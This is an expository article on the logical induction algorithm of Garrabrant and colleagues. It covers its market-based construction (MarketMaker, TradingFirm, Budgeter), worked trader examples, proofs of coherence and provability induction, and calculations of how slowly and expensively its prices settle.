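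At that point the rule changes none of the prices. If the trader buys shares in a sentence, their price must already be $1, because the rule would raise any lower price. Likewise, any shares the trader sells must already be priced at $0. The trader therefore cannot gain in any world.

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the prices exist but does not show how to find them, and they may not be fractions. MarketMaker therefore tries the possible tables of fractional prices one by one. For each table, it checks every combination of true and false for the sentences the trader trades. It stops at the first table for which the trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in every combination, where n is the day number. Such a table exists because the trades change continuously with the prices, and fractions can be arbitrarily close to the exact solution. The search therefore always ends, though it may take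 extremely long.

The trader can then gain at most 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2, 12.5 cents on day 3 and so on. Its total gain stays below a dollar in every world, plausible or not, so it does not exploit the prices. MarketMaker sets these prices without using any theorems.

### Combining all traders into one

MarketMaker can handle only one trader, but there are infinitely many efficiently computable ones. TradingFirm combines them into a single trader that exploits the prices if any of them does.

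TradingFirm first needs a list of the traders. No program can always determine whether another program runs in polynomial time, so TradingFirm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial and enforces the time limit. On day n, it runs each program it is using for the number of steps that the paired polynomial allows. If the program has output a valid trading strategy by then, TradingFirm uses it. Otherwise, that trader does nothing for the day. Every efficiently computable trader appears on this list. TradingFirm starts with the first trader on day 1 and adds one more each day, so it combines only finitely many on any day.

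If their trades were simply added up, one trader's unlimited losses could cancel another's unlimited gains. Budgeter prevents this by giving a trader a budget of b dollars and making sure that its losses never exceed b in any plausible world. Each day, it multiplies the trader's whole order by the largest factor, up to 1, that the trader can afford in every plausible world. Suppose a trader with a budget of $1 wants to buy ten shares of a sentence at 40 cents each, and the process has not settled that sentence. The trader could lose $4, so Budgeter cuts the order to a quarter, or 2.5 shares. If the process has already revealed that the sentence is true, the purchase can't lose money in any plausible world, and Budgeter leaves the order alone.

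Budgeter also tracks how the trader would have done without a limit, and stops the trader for good if it would have lost b dollars or more in any world that was plausible at the time. The trader's trades go through unchanged until the first day on which it could overspend.

Nobody knows in advance how large a budget a successful trader needs, so TradingFirm includes a copy of each trader with a budget of $1, another with $2, and so on. It multiplies the trades of the kth trader with budget b by a weight of 2^(−k−b), which is 1/32,768 for the tenth trader with a budget of $5. Each copy can lose at most its budget times its weight, so all the copies together can lose at most $2. There are infinitely many copies, but on any given day budgets above some size don't restrict the trades, so the program can add up the copies in finite time.

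On each day, TradingFirm works out its combined strategy from the previous days' prices, and MarketMaker sets the new prices against it. Suppose that some efficient trader, say the tenth on the list, exploited these prices. It joins the firm on day 10, but missing the first nine days changes its net worth by only a limited amount, so it would still exploit the prices. By definition, a trader that exploits the prices risks only a limited amount. If this trader risks less than $5, Budgeter never interferes with the copy that has a $5 budget. The firm would then receive 1/32,768 of an unlimited profit, which is still unlimited, and the other copies could reduce it by at most $2. But MarketMaker keeps the firm's total gain below $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the prices.

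The same numbers limit how much each trader can win. If the firm can gain at most $1 and the other copies can lose at most $2, this copy can gain at most 3 × 32,768, or $98,304. This limit is loose, and it doubles with each step down the list. The order of the list is arbitrary, but moving a trader from 10th place to 30th divides its weight by about a million. That doesn't affect the proof, but it can affect prices for a long time, along with any decisions that depend on them.

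### An example with two traders

Suppose the firm contains only two traders, A and B, each with a budget of $1, and they bet on a new sentence each day. On its own, A would buy 0.9 − p shares at a price of p, so it buys below 90 cents and sells above that. B would buy 0.3 − p shares. Their weights are 0.25 and 0.125, so within the firm A buys 0.25(0.9 − p) shares and B buys 0.125(0.3 − p).

MarketMaker sets the price at 0.70, where the two trades add up to zero because A buys 0.05 of a share and B sells the same amount. The reasoner therefore gives the sentence a probability of 70%, a number neither trader would have produced alone.

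Now suppose the sentences keep turning out to be true, and the deductive process reveals each one before the traders bet on the next. (If the proofs took longer, Budgeter would restrict both traders sooner, because it counts every unsettled bet at its worst plausible value.) Each time, A buys 0.05 shares at 70 cents a share, and each share turns out to be worth a dollar, so A gains 0.05 × $0.30, or 1.5 cents. B loses the same amount. B's budget is $1 and its weight is 0.125, so it can lose 12.5 cents within the firm. After eight sentences it has lost 12 cents.

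| Sentence | A's trade (shares) | B's trade (shares) | Price | B's remaining budget within the firm, after the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0.70 | 11.0 cents |
| 8th | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0.70 | 0.5 cents |
| 9th | +0.025 | −0.025 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 10th | 0 | none | 0.90 | 0 |

On the ninth sentence, B can no longer afford its usual trade. Budgeter reduces the trade to what half a cent can cover, and the price rises to 0.80. From the tenth sentence on, A is the only trader left and the price is 0.90. The full algorithm would also include copies of B with larger budgets, so B would lose its influence in steps. The price would still start at 0.70, but it would rise only to 0.78 when the first copy of B stopped.

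A price of 90 cents is still too low for sentences that are always true, but A has no reason to raise it. Suppose a third trader, C, starts buying 1 − p shares with a weight of 0.0625. The price rises to 92 cents, where A sells a little to C and loses 0.04 cents on each sentence. A started with 25 cents to lose within the firm and has won 12.5 cents from B, so it can hold the price down for about 940 more sentences. Then A runs out of money, C is left alone, and the price goes to a dollar. Without its winnings from B, A would have lasted for only 625 sentences.

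### How the reasoner learns from inconsistency

The mechanism that corrects a misjudged frequency in the two-trader example also corrects contradictions, without waiting for a proof. Suppose one trader, with a weight of 0.25 and a budget of $1, always tries to push the prices of both a sentence and its negation towards 60 cents. At prices p and q, it buys 0.25(0.6 − p) shares in the sentence and 0.25(0.6 − q) in the negation. A second trader, with a weight of 0.125, looks only at the sum of the two prices. It sells 0.125(p + q − 1) shares in each, which means it buys when the sum is below $1.

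The prices settle at 55 cents each. Every day, the second trader sells 0.0125 of a share in the sentence and the same amount in its negation, and the first trader buys them. Exactly one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the second trader collects $1.10 for each pair of shares and owes $1.00. It gains an eighth of a cent a day, and the first trader loses the same amount. The first trader can lose at most 25 cents within the firm, so it lasts 200 days. After that, MarketMaker has to choose prices that add up to almost exactly a dollar. This happens even if the deductive process never settles the sentence, and neither trader needs any information about what the sentence means.

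The reasoner learns from its own inconsistencies in the sense that its past errors affect its later prices through the simulated traders. Traders that profited from an error have more capital to correct later errors of the same kind, while those that lost have less or have stopped trading. The reasoner does not search its old probabilities for contradictions, and it has no separate rule for revising a probability when a proof arrives.

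The weights of 2^(−k−b) never change, even as a trader's capital grows. But a trader that has made money can lose more before Budgeter limits it. Some traders, like A, keep their trades the same size and last longer. Others make larger trades as their winnings grow, which Budgeter allows as long as they can cover the worst plausible outcome.

New theorems also influence the prices through the traders' accounts. TradingFirm uses the theorems only to apply Budgeter, and MarketMaker does not use them. A proof rules out some worlds, which changes the most each trader could lose and therefore how much it can trade the next day. A trader's program can search for proofs of its own, but what it finds affects the prices only through its trades. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge in their shorter 2017 paper that how their reasoner updates its beliefs is not very transparent. The small examples are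 easy to follow, but in the full algorithm a change in one price may come from thousands of traders reacting to one another.

Garrabrant and colleagues think the method works partly because each trader can be narrow. They compare the method to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, which combines the forecasts of all possible programs and gives simpler programs more weight. Each of Solomonoff's programs has to predict everything the reasoner will observe, but a trader can use the prices that result from all the trades and specialise in correcting one kind of flaw. For example, a trader might only compare the prices of A and "not not A", buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one.

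The algorithm needs no information about what the sentences mean. It could receive the theorems of arithmetic as a list of statements about numbered sentences, such as "#92305 or #19666 is true" and "#8517 is false". According to Garrabrant and colleagues, it would develop accurate beliefs about arithmetic from this list alone, or about set theory if it received the theorems of set theory instead.

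## Why the probabilities become coherent

To show that a reasoner's beliefs become accurate, Garrabrant and colleagues do not need to look inside the algorithm. They derive its good properties from the criterion alone, so the results hold for any logical inductor, however it sets its prices. The main proofs follow the same procedure:

1. Suppose the prices have some fault of at least a fixed size ε, and that it recurs forever.
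2. Write down a trader that profits from the fault.
3. Replace abrupt rules such as "buy below 40 cents" with gradual ones, so that the trades depend continuously on the prices.
4. Limit how much the trader can lose in any plausible world.
5. Show that its gains still have no upper limit.

Such a trader would exploit the prices, which the criterion rules out, so the fault can occur only finitely many times, though the criterion sets no limit on that number. The argument requires only that one of the infinitely many efficiently computable traders has the right numbers written into its program. Nobody has to find that trader or know the size of the fault.

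### Why each price settles

If the price of a sentence never settles, it keeps crossing some range of prices. Suppose it falls below 40 cents and rises above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader can then repeatedly buy a share below 40 cents, wait, and sell it above 60, gaining at least 20 cents each time.

This trader breaks the continuity rule, because its behaviour changes abruptly at 40 and 60 cents. It also needs a limit on its purchases, since a trader that bought more and more shares between sales would risk more and more money. Garrabrant and colleagues solve both problems with one formula. If the trader held h shares at the end of the previous day, today it buys

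(1 − h) · low − h · high

shares, where a negative number means selling. Here "low" rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the price falls from 45 to 40 cents, and "high" rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the price climbs from 55 to 60 cents. The trader never buys more than 1 − h shares or sells more than h, so it always holds between zero and one. Over five days it might trade like this:

| Price | Trade (shares) | Shares held | Cash |
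|---|---|---|---|
| $0.42 | +0.6 | 0.6 | −$0.252 |
| $0.40 | +0.4 | 1.0 | −$0.412 |
| $0.50 | 0 | 1.0 | −$0.412 |
| $0.58 | −0.6 | 0.4 | −$0.064 |
| $0.62 | −0.4 | 0 | +$0.184 |

The trader pays at most 45 cents a share and receives at least 55, so it gains at least 10 cents each time it buys and sells a full share. It never sells a share it doesn't hold, so it can never be more than 45 cents down. If the price keeps crossing the range, the trader's cash grows without limit whatever the shares turn out to be worth, so it exploits the prices. The formula for day n refers to all the earlier trades, but it only repeats the same rule n times, so a program can write it out in polynomial time.

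In a logical inductor, the price of every sentence must therefore converge. This includes sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute, so the reasoner would eventually settle on a probability for Goldbach's conjecture even if it were one of them.

### Why the settled prices are coherent

Prices could settle and still be inconsistent with one another. Garrabrant and colleagues rule this out by constructing a separate trader for each way of violating Gaifman's three conditions.

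Suppose the price of a theorem settles at 93 cents. From some day s on, the price stays below 95 cents and the deductive process has revealed enough to make the theorem true in every plausible world. A trader whose program contains the number s waits until that day and then buys one share a day, gaining at least 5 cents on each. If the price of a refutable sentence settles above 0, a trader can gain in the same way by selling a share every day.

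For the third condition, suppose the axioms prove that A and B cannot both be true, but the prices settle at 35 cents for A, 25 cents for B and 70 cents for "A or B". Once the process has shown that A and B exclude each other, a trader can buy one share in each for a total of 60 cents and sell a share in "A or B" for 70. The payouts cancel, as in a Dutch book, so the trader keeps 10 cents and can repeat the trade every day. If "A or B" is too cheap instead, the trader buys it and sells A and B.

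The limiting probabilities therefore meet all three conditions. The limiting probability of an open sentence is also never 0 or 1. If the sentence's price fell towards 0, a trader would exploit the prices by buying one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents and so on. A similar trader that sells shares rules out a limit of 1. The reasoner can be completely sure of an open sentence for a while, but it eventually corrects the mistake.

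### Believing theorems before anyone proves them

Demski's 2012 algorithm was already coherent in the limit. A logical inductor is also accurate about many sentences long before the deductive process proves or disproves them.

Suppose that the slow program prg always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms cannot prove this in general. For each n, the sentence "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" is still a theorem, because running prg on n proves it. Suppose the deductive process needs 1 day to prove the first of these sentences, 10 days for the second, 100 for the third and so on, so that the tenth takes a billion days. A reasoner that waited for the proofs would fall further and further behind.

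Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns to assign high probabilities to theorems before it has proofs of them. If a program can write down the nth theorem in a sequence in time polynomial in n, then the probability the inductor assigns to that theorem on day n converges to 1 as n grows. They call this result provability induction. For a sequence of refutable sentences that meets the same condition, the probabilities converge to 0.

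To see why, suppose the price of the day's sentence keeps dropping below 95 cents. A trader buys a share at that price, waits until the process has proved the sentence, gains at least 5 cents, and looks for the next sentence priced below 95 cents. To limit its risk, it never holds more than one share in total of unproven sentences. It may wait a billion days between purchases, but every share eventually pays, so its total gain grows without limit.

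The trader also has to check which of its shares the process has settled. A full check may take longer than polynomial time, so the trader spends only a limited number of steps on it each day. It may therefore treat a share as unproven long after the proof has appeared, but this only makes it trade less often.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the relationship between the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan was famous for producing remarkable formulas, often without rigorous proofs, and Hardy tried to verify them. After confirming enough, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one even if its proof was far too difficult for him. In the same way, the reasoner comes to trust a program that has produced only theorems so far, provided it continues to do so.

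Provability induction also leads the reasoner to expect that any particular search for a contradiction in the axioms of Peano arithmetic will fail. If the axioms are consistent, then for each n it is a theorem that no proof of at most 2^(2^n) symbols derives a contradiction from them, since one could check every proof up to that length. A program can write these sentences quickly, so the reasoner becomes nearly sure of the nth one by day n. But the sentence that no proof of *any* length derives a contradiction is open, by another of Gödel's theorems. Its probability therefore settles strictly between 0 and 1, and the reasoner never becomes certain that the axioms are consistent.

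Timely learning means giving the nth sentence nearly the right probability by day n, for all large n. Matching the nth sentence to the nth day is an arbitrary choice. The even-numbered sentences also form a sequence that can be written quickly, and so do the odd-numbered ones, so the reasoner must eventually keep up with two sentences a day. Sentences 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on form another such sequence, so for large n the reasoner gives sentence n² nearly the right probability by day n.

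### Keeping what it learns, and learning it early

Provability induction alone would allow the reasoner to be right about the nth sentence on day n and wrong about it a week later. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a separate result, persistence of knowledge, that rules this out. Suppose a program can quickly compute the limiting probabilities of a quickly written sequence of sentences, as when they all equal 1. Then for large n, the price of the nth sentence stays close to its limiting value from day n onwards. Roughly speaking, if prices kept dipping, a trader could buy during the dips and sell after the recoveries.

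Another result, preemptive learning, applies even when the limiting probabilities follow no computable pattern. Suppose the price of every sentence in a quickly written sequence will at some point reach at least 70 cents, perhaps long after the reasoner first considers the sentence. Then for large n, the price of the nth sentence is already about 70 cents or more on day n. If it were often only 60 cents, a trader could buy then and resell when the price reached 70. Likewise, if the price of every sentence will at some point fall to 30 cents or less, then for large n the price of the nth sentence is already about 30 cents or less on day n.

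Preemptive learning rules out a reasoner that always reaches a sensible estimate, but always late. It does not guarantee that the estimate is sensible, because it only relates a sentence's price on day n to that sentence's later prices.

### Respecting relations between unsettled sentences

Provability induction makes the reasoner nearly sure that prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2. Each of the sentences "prg(n) = 0", "prg(n) = 1" and "prg(n) = 2" is true for some n and false for others. The reasoner may be unable to predict which one is true for a given n, but it can still learn that exactly one of them is.

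Suppose that on day n the three prices are 50, 40 and 25 cents. A trader sells one share in each sentence for a total of $1.15. Once the process has revealed enough to show that exactly one of the sentences is true, even if not which one, the trader owes $1 in every plausible world and has gained 15 cents. Until then, all three sentences are true in some plausible worlds, where the trader would owe $3, so it has to wait before repeating the trade with another value of n. If the prices add up to less than $1, it buys one share in each sentence instead.

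If the total kept differing from a dollar by some fixed amount, this trader would exploit the prices. The sum of the three probabilities for prg(n) on day n must therefore approach 1 as n increases. This is the third condition of inductive coherence, but here it holds for any fixed number of sequences instead of only three.

Garrabrant and colleagues extend the result to every linear relation between the truth values of sentences, provided a program can write down the relations quickly. Suppose that whenever a second program, helper, gives an error on input n, prg(n) is 0. The reasoner learns to make "prg(n) = 0" at least about as probable as "helper(n) gives an error". Or suppose that sentences come in groups of seven and exactly three in each group are true, but finding out which three is hard. The reasoner learns to make the seven probabilities in a group add up to about 3. If it then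 refutes one of the seven, that sentence's probability falls to 0 and the others rise to keep the total near 3.

This does not make the reasoner coherent on any particular day. It learns to respect different relations on different days, and because there are infinitely many, there are always some it has not yet learned.

### Two kinds of digits of pi

How much the reasoner must know about the digits of pi depends on which digits it considers. Known methods compute the nth digit in time polynomial in n, so on day n a trader can calculate that digit, then buy the sentence "the nth digit of pi is a 7" if it is true and sell it if it is false. To avoid exploitation, the reasoner must learn to give the nth sentence, by day n, a probability near 1 if it is true and near 0 if it is false.

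In their summary, Garrabrant and colleagues say that a logical inductor gives these sentences a probability of about 10% if the late digits are hard to predict. Their detailed example uses the digit at position Ack(n, n), because the nth digit is too easy to predict. Ack is the Ackermann function, which is easy to define but grows very fast. In its usual version, Ack(3, 3) is 61 and Ack(4, 4) is 2^(2^(2^65536)) − 3. A program can quickly write "digit number Ack(n, n) of pi is a 7", but no known method could find the digit in time.

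For such cases, Garrabrant and colleagues use a condition similar to the one in the general Benford test. A sequence of sentences that the axioms settle is pseudorandom with frequency p if the fraction of true sentences approaches p among those picked out by any efficiently computable rule that selects infinitely many of them. Here the rule can also depend continuously on the prices. They prove that the price of the nth sentence on day n then converges to p. If the Ackermann digits of pi are pseudorandom in this sense, which seems likely but is unproven, the probability of a 7 approaches 10%.

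The proof uses almost the same trader as the proof of provability induction. Suppose the price keeps dropping below p − ε. The trader buys when this happens and never holds more than one unsettled share in total. Any one purchase may lose money, because some of the sentences are false. But the trader's purchases follow an efficiently computable rule for picking sentences, so by the definition of pseudorandomness, about a fraction p of its shares pay a dollar in the long run. It pays less than p for each share, so its gains grow without limit. Provability induction is the special case with p = 1, because any rule for picking sentences from a sequence of theorems picks only true ones.

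The same result applies to a less reliable Ramanujan. If 95% of his formulas were true and nobody could find a pattern in the errors, the probability of each new formula would approach 95%.

One might also want the reasoner to be calibrated, so that about 80% of the sentences it considers 80% likely are true. Garrabrant and colleagues show that this holds in the long run if the fraction of true sentences converges, but it may not. For example, the sentences might come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where all the sentences in the kth group are true if digit number Ack(k, k) of pi is even, and false otherwise. A sensible reasoner gives each of these sentences a probability of 50%. But if the tenth group is true, its billion sentences bring the fraction of true sentences so far to at least about 90%. If the eleventh is false, the fraction then falls to about 10% or less. The reasoner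 looks badly calibrated most of the time, although no better estimate was available. To cover such cases, Garrabrant and colleagues use a looser definition that tests the sequence only with rules that pick sentences far enough apart. Their reasoner's probabilities then approach 50%, again assuming that nobody can predict the digits.

### Is it reasonable to demand the nth digit?

A logical inductor must give the correct nth binary digit of pi a probability near 1 by day n, for all large n. A researcher objected in 2026 that this is an absurd thing to require of a limited mind. According to the objection, an intelligent reasoner should notice that every decimal digit of 1/3 is a 3 and believe it about all the digits at once. But the binary digits of pi have no known pattern, and knowing the first 99 does not help anyone guess the hundredth. A sensible reasoner would notice that they look random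 and give each one a probability of 1/2 until it had a reason to calculate it.

The objection is correct about what the criterion requires. A trader can profit from a calculation as easily as from a pattern, so the reasoner has to keep up with traders who use either. It must do this for every quickly computable sequence, whether or not anyone cares about the answers. A person with limited time shouldn't think this way, since most of the effort would be wasted.

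The objection concerns the choice of traders and does not affect the theorems. A trader with polynomial time can calculate the nth digit on day n, but Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the framework does not depend on polynomial time. If traders had to finish within about n² steps, for example, the reasoner would have less to learn and could run faster, but it would miss more patterns.

### Trusting its later beliefs

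Sentences of Peano arithmetic can describe computer programs, including the one that computes the reasoner's probabilities. The reasoner therefore also assigns probabilities to sentences about its own future probabilities.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns not to expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction. For large n, its price for the nth sentence on day n is close to the price it expects, on average, to give that sentence on some chosen later day, such as day 2n. Suppose it kept pricing sentences at 60 cents while expecting to price them at 70 cents later. Traders could profit by buying early if that expectation was right, or by betting against the expectation if it was wrong.

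The reasoner also learns to treat its later beliefs as better informed than its present ones. Suppose it now gives a sentence a probability of 30% and sees a 20% chance that it will later be more than 95% sure of it. If it assumes it will become that sure, it gives the sentence a probability of at least about 95%. It must therefore give a probability of at least about 19% (95% of 20%) to both becoming that sure and the sentence being true.

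Paradoxical sentences are the exception, where the reasoner rightly expects to know better than its later self. One example is a sentence that is true exactly when the reasoner's probability for it on a certain later day is below 50%. If that probability turns out to be 50% or more, the sentence is false. The reasoner can work this out in advance, so it gives the sentence a probability near 0 conditional on the later probability being 50% or more.

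Garrabrant and colleagues allow for this by replacing the sharp condition "the later probability is above 50%" with one that takes effect gradually around 50%. If the reasoner learns that its later probability will be extremely close to 50%, but not on which side, it also gives the sentence a probability of about 50%.

### Why the limiting probabilities fail the criterion

A reasoner that published the limiting probabilities from the first day, and never changed them, would fail the criterion, because a trader could exploit its prices. This happens even though the limiting probabilities ought to be the reasoner's best, if it expects its beliefs to keep improving. Some process other than a program would have to supply these prices, since no program can compute coherent probabilities for all sentences of arithmetic, but a trader could exploit them even then.

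The trader needs an endless list of yes-or-no questions, each of which the axioms leave open no matter how the earlier ones are answered. Gödel's methods provide such a list. The first ten questions have 2^10, or 1,024, possible combinations of answers. Exactly one combination is true in any plausible world, so coherent prices for the combinations add up to a dollar, and at least one combination must cost no more than 1/1,024 of a dollar.

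The trader goes through the combinations for one question, then for two questions, then for three, and so on. Each day it sells the shares it bought the day before and spends up to a dollar on the next combination. The prices never change, so it gets back exactly what it paid. A dollar buys about 1,024 shares in the cheap combination of ten answers, and they are worth about $1,024 in any plausible world where that combination is true. With twenty questions, a dollar can buy shares worth about a million dollars in some plausible world. The trader's net worth never falls below −$1 and has no upper limit, so it exploits the prices.

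A logical inductor can avoid this because its prices, unlike fixed ones, can move in response to the trader. If a combination's price falls by 10% between the purchase and the sale, a trader that spent a dollar on it loses 10 cents. Over endless purchases, such losses can add up without limit, so the trader's risk is no longer limited to a fixed amount.

This result is consistent with the theorem that a logical inductor is coherent in the limit. The criterion applies to how the prices respond to traders and new theorems from day to day, not to the limiting probabilities treated as a separate sequence of prices. The reasoner also still expects its later beliefs to be better than its present ones.

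The result shows that the criterion is oddly strict, because it counts gains in any plausible world, however far-fetched. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a program can list infinitely many sentences that are consistent with one another and with the axioms, the limiting probability that the first n are all true stays above some fixed positive number for every n. The trader's gains can therefore be unlimited only in worlds whose answers to the open questions no program could list, and it is hard to see why a reasoner should guard against gains in such worlds.

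One could relax the criterion by counting unlimited gains only if they occur in a set of worlds with positive probability. Researchers have also discussed a weaker criterion that constant prices can meet. According to an unpublished result, any method of setting prices that met this weaker criterion for every possible deductive process would also meet the original, so adopting it would change little.

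## How long coherence takes

A logical inductor eventually stops making mistakes of any given kind, but the theorems do not establish how soon. For the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues, one can calculate an upper limit on the number of some kinds of mistakes, but no program can calculate in general when the last one will occur. The amount of computing the algorithm needs each day depends on details it leaves open, but even a small example requires an impractically large amount.

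### Counting the mistakes

The limit of $98,304 on what the tenth trader can win with a $5 budget is one case of a general formula. Let G be the gain, before weighting, of the kth trader's copy with a budget of b dollars, on any day and in any plausible world. Since TradingFirm gains at most $1 in total and its other copies lose at most $2,

2^(−k−b) · G − 2 ≤ 1, so G ≤ 3 · 2^(k+b)

Garrabrant and colleagues prove both facts behind this inequality, but use them only to show that G cannot grow without limit. They did not publish the numbers below, which are calculated from their proofs.

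Suppose the deductive process has revealed a theorem, and a trader buys one share in it every day from then on. Each share is worth a dollar in every plausible world. The trader never loses money, so Budgeter leaves its trades alone even if its budget is only $1. Each day it gains the difference between a dollar and the price. If the trader is 20th on the list, these differences can add up to at most 3 × 2^21, or $6,291,456, over all future days. Every day on which the price is below 95 cents adds more than 5 cents to the total, so there can be at most 125,829,120 such days, or about 126 million. (The trader joins the firm on day 20, so the count leaves out any earlier days.)

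This limit is loose. The trader's copies with budgets of $2, $3 and so on make the same trades. Counting their gains as well halves the limit to about 63 million days. If the algorithm's days were ordinary days, that would still be more than 170,000 years.

The calculation also applies to a sentence and its negation, whose prices should add up to $1. Suppose a trader looks at a new pair like this every day. It sells a share in each sentence if the prices add up to $1.05 or more, and buys a share in each if they add up to 95 cents or less. In between, it trades in proportion to the error. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the trader never loses, and it gains at least 5 cents whenever the total is off by 5 cents or more. If the trader is 20th on the list, the total can be that far off on at most 126 million days, even if nobody ever proves or refutes any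 of the sentences.

The calculation is much less useful when a trader has to wait for its profit. The trader behind provability induction buys a theorem for less than 95 cents before the proof appears, and never holds more than one unproven share. In 20th place, it can make at most about 126 million such purchases. But suppose again that the nth theorem takes 10^(n−1) days to prove. If the prices stay too low, the trader buys the 2nd theorem on day 2 and waits until day 10. It then buys the 10th theorem and waits until day one billion, when it buys the billionth theorem and waits for 10^999,999,999 days. In the meantime, the reasoner can misprice every theorem without losing anything more to this trader. The number of such mistakes is still finite, but knowing that the trader can make at most 126 million purchases is almost no help in estimating it.

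Twentieth place is also unrealistically early. Suppose TradingFirm lists programs in order of length. A program of 100 bits, about as much information as twelve characters of text, comes after all the shorter ones, so its place k is more than 10^30. Pairing every program with every polynomial pushes it further back. The limit grows like 2^k, so for this program it has more than 10^29 digits.

The limit has to differ from trader to trader, because a trader's program can contain facts that the reasoner has had no time to work out. Suppose exactly one of a thousand sentences is true, and the reasoner can't tell them apart, so it gives each a probability of about 1/1,000. A trader whose program happens to name the true one can buy it for a tenth of a cent and multiply its money by a thousand. There are always harder questions of this kind, and always a trader with the answers written into its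 program, so there is no day after which no trader can make more than a small profit.

### No program can calculate the date

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable rule can predict when a logical inductor's price for a theorem will settle near 1. Such a rule would take any sentence and a tolerance ε and output a day such that, if the sentence is a theorem, its price stays above 1 − ε on every later day. The rule would have to output a day for every sentence, because its user does not yet know which sentences are theorems.

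We could then find out whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches side by side:

1. Look for a proof of the sentence.
2. Look for a tolerance ε and a day later than the one f names for it, on which the price is 1 − ε or less.

If the sentence is a theorem, the first search finds a proof, and the second never succeeds because f is correct for theorems. If the sentence is not a theorem, the first search goes on forever, but the limiting probability is below 1, because a logical inductor's probability goes to 0 for a refutable sentence and settles strictly between 0 and 1 for an open one. If it settles at 0.97, for example, and the tolerance is 0.01, the probability eventually stays below 0.99. It is therefore below 0.99 on some day later than the day given by f, and the second search succeeds.

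One of the searches therefore always succeeds and settles whether the sentence is a theorem. No program can do this for every sentence of arithmetic, so f cannot be computable. The argument uses only properties that all logical inductors share, so a better logical induction algorithm would not make f computable.

This is compatible with the limit of 126 million days. That count starts only when the deductive process reveals the theorem, and no program can always predict whether or when that will happen. Even after the proof, the limit restricts how many bad days there can be but not when they occur. The calculation allows the price to stay at 99 cents for a hundred million days and then drop to 90 cents for one day.

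We can calculate a date for a weaker result, a run of a million good days. Suppose we divide the days after the proof into stretches of a million. There are at most 125,829,120 bad days, so at least one of the first 125,829,121 stretches has none. A run of a million good days must therefore occur within about 126 trillion days of the proof, but we can't tell from this whether more bad days will follow it.

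In ordinary probability theory, too, it can be possible to bound how many times a sequence fluctuates without being able to compute when it will settle. A martingale is a sequence of random amounts, such as a gambler's money in a fair game, whose expected next value always equals its present value. A supermartingale also allows unfavourable games, and a submartingale also allows favourable ones. Such sequences converge under mild conditions, but *On quantitative convergence for stochastic processes* (2024) points out that submartingales and supermartingales generally have no computable rate of convergence without extra assumptions. It studies how often a sequence crosses a given range or fluctuates by a given amount, which is easier to bound.

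One can count a logical inductor's crossings in the same way. The trader that buys at 45 cents or less and sells at 55 or more gains at least 10 cents on each full share, so if it is in 20th place, it can do this at most about 63 million times. This limit holds for open sentences too, although nobody can compute in general where their prices will settle.

### What a day of reasoning costs

Garrabrant and colleagues describe the running time of their algorithm as "underspecified". They designed the algorithm to make the proofs clear, and left open the order in which TradingFirm lists the traders and MarketMaker tries the prices. If a program paired with the polynomial n^100 is near the top of TradingFirm's list, TradingFirm may have to run it for 2^100 steps on day 2, which is more than 10^30. MarketMaker stops at the first table of prices that works, so its search could end immediately or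 take an extremely long time, depending on which tables come first.

MarketMaker may have to search a very large number of price tables. Suppose the firm trades only 20 sentences, and MarketMaker considers only prices in whole cents. Each sentence has 101 possible prices, so there are 101^20 possible tables, or about 10^40. For each table, MarketMaker goes through all 2^20 combinations of true and false, about a million. Trying everything would take about 10^46 checks. A computer that made a billion billion checks per second would need about 400 billion billion years.

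Part of this is easy to avoid. MarketMaker has to allow for every combination of true and false, so the trader's best case is that every sentence it buys is true and every sentence it sells is false. Finding that case takes 20 steps instead of a million. The search would still take nearly 8 million billion years, because the number of tables to try is the same.

Prices in whole cents may also be too coarse. On day 20, the firm's gain must be at most 2^(−20) dollars, or about a ten-thousandth of a cent, and the permitted gain halves every day. Each time the grid of prices is made twice as fine, the number of tables for 20 sentences grows about a millionfold. Better search methods exist than trying every table, but finding the kind of point that Brouwer's theorem guarantees is hard in general if we know only that the trades are continuous.

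Budgeter adds more computation. To find the most a trader could lose, it has to compute which combinations of true and false are consistent with the theorems revealed so far, and no fast general method for doing this is known. TradingFirm also can't save time by ignoring traders with tiny weights, because the criterion covers them too.

Garrabrant and colleagues expect some tradeoff between the computing a logical inductor does each day and the number of days its prices take to settle, but they leave its size for others to work out. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* gives a short proof sketch of one result about this tradeoff. The construction starts with a logical inductor that no polynomial-time trader can exploit and keeps only its prices on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the nth day kept is day 2^(2^n). If we renumber these days 1, 2,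 3 and so on, and select and renumber the deductive process's days in the same way, we get a logical inductor that even exponential-time traders cannot exploit. This works because by day 2^(2^n), a polynomial-time trader has had enough time to do anything an exponential-time trader could do by day n.

Waiting can therefore replace a stronger standard, but the wait is very long. Day 5 of the stronger reasoner is day 4,294,967,296 of the weaker one, so the number of days does not measure speed unless one knows how much computing goes into each day.

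### Forecasting with partial knowledge

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) extends the construction beyond mathematics, to a forecaster that predicts the rest of a sequence from the observations so far. Many forecasting methods choose among complete models, each of which assigns a probability to every possible future. Their guarantees often assume that one of the models is exactly right, which is unrealistic if the world is more complicated than the forecaster.

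Kosoy's incomplete models describe some features of the observations and leave the rest open. For example, a model of a sequence of zeros and ones might contain only the rule that the second digit in each pair repeats the first. The model would be true even if the first digits came from a process far too complex for the forecaster to predict. Another model might contain the rule that a noisy sensor shows each of three readings with at least 10% probability, whatever it is measuring.

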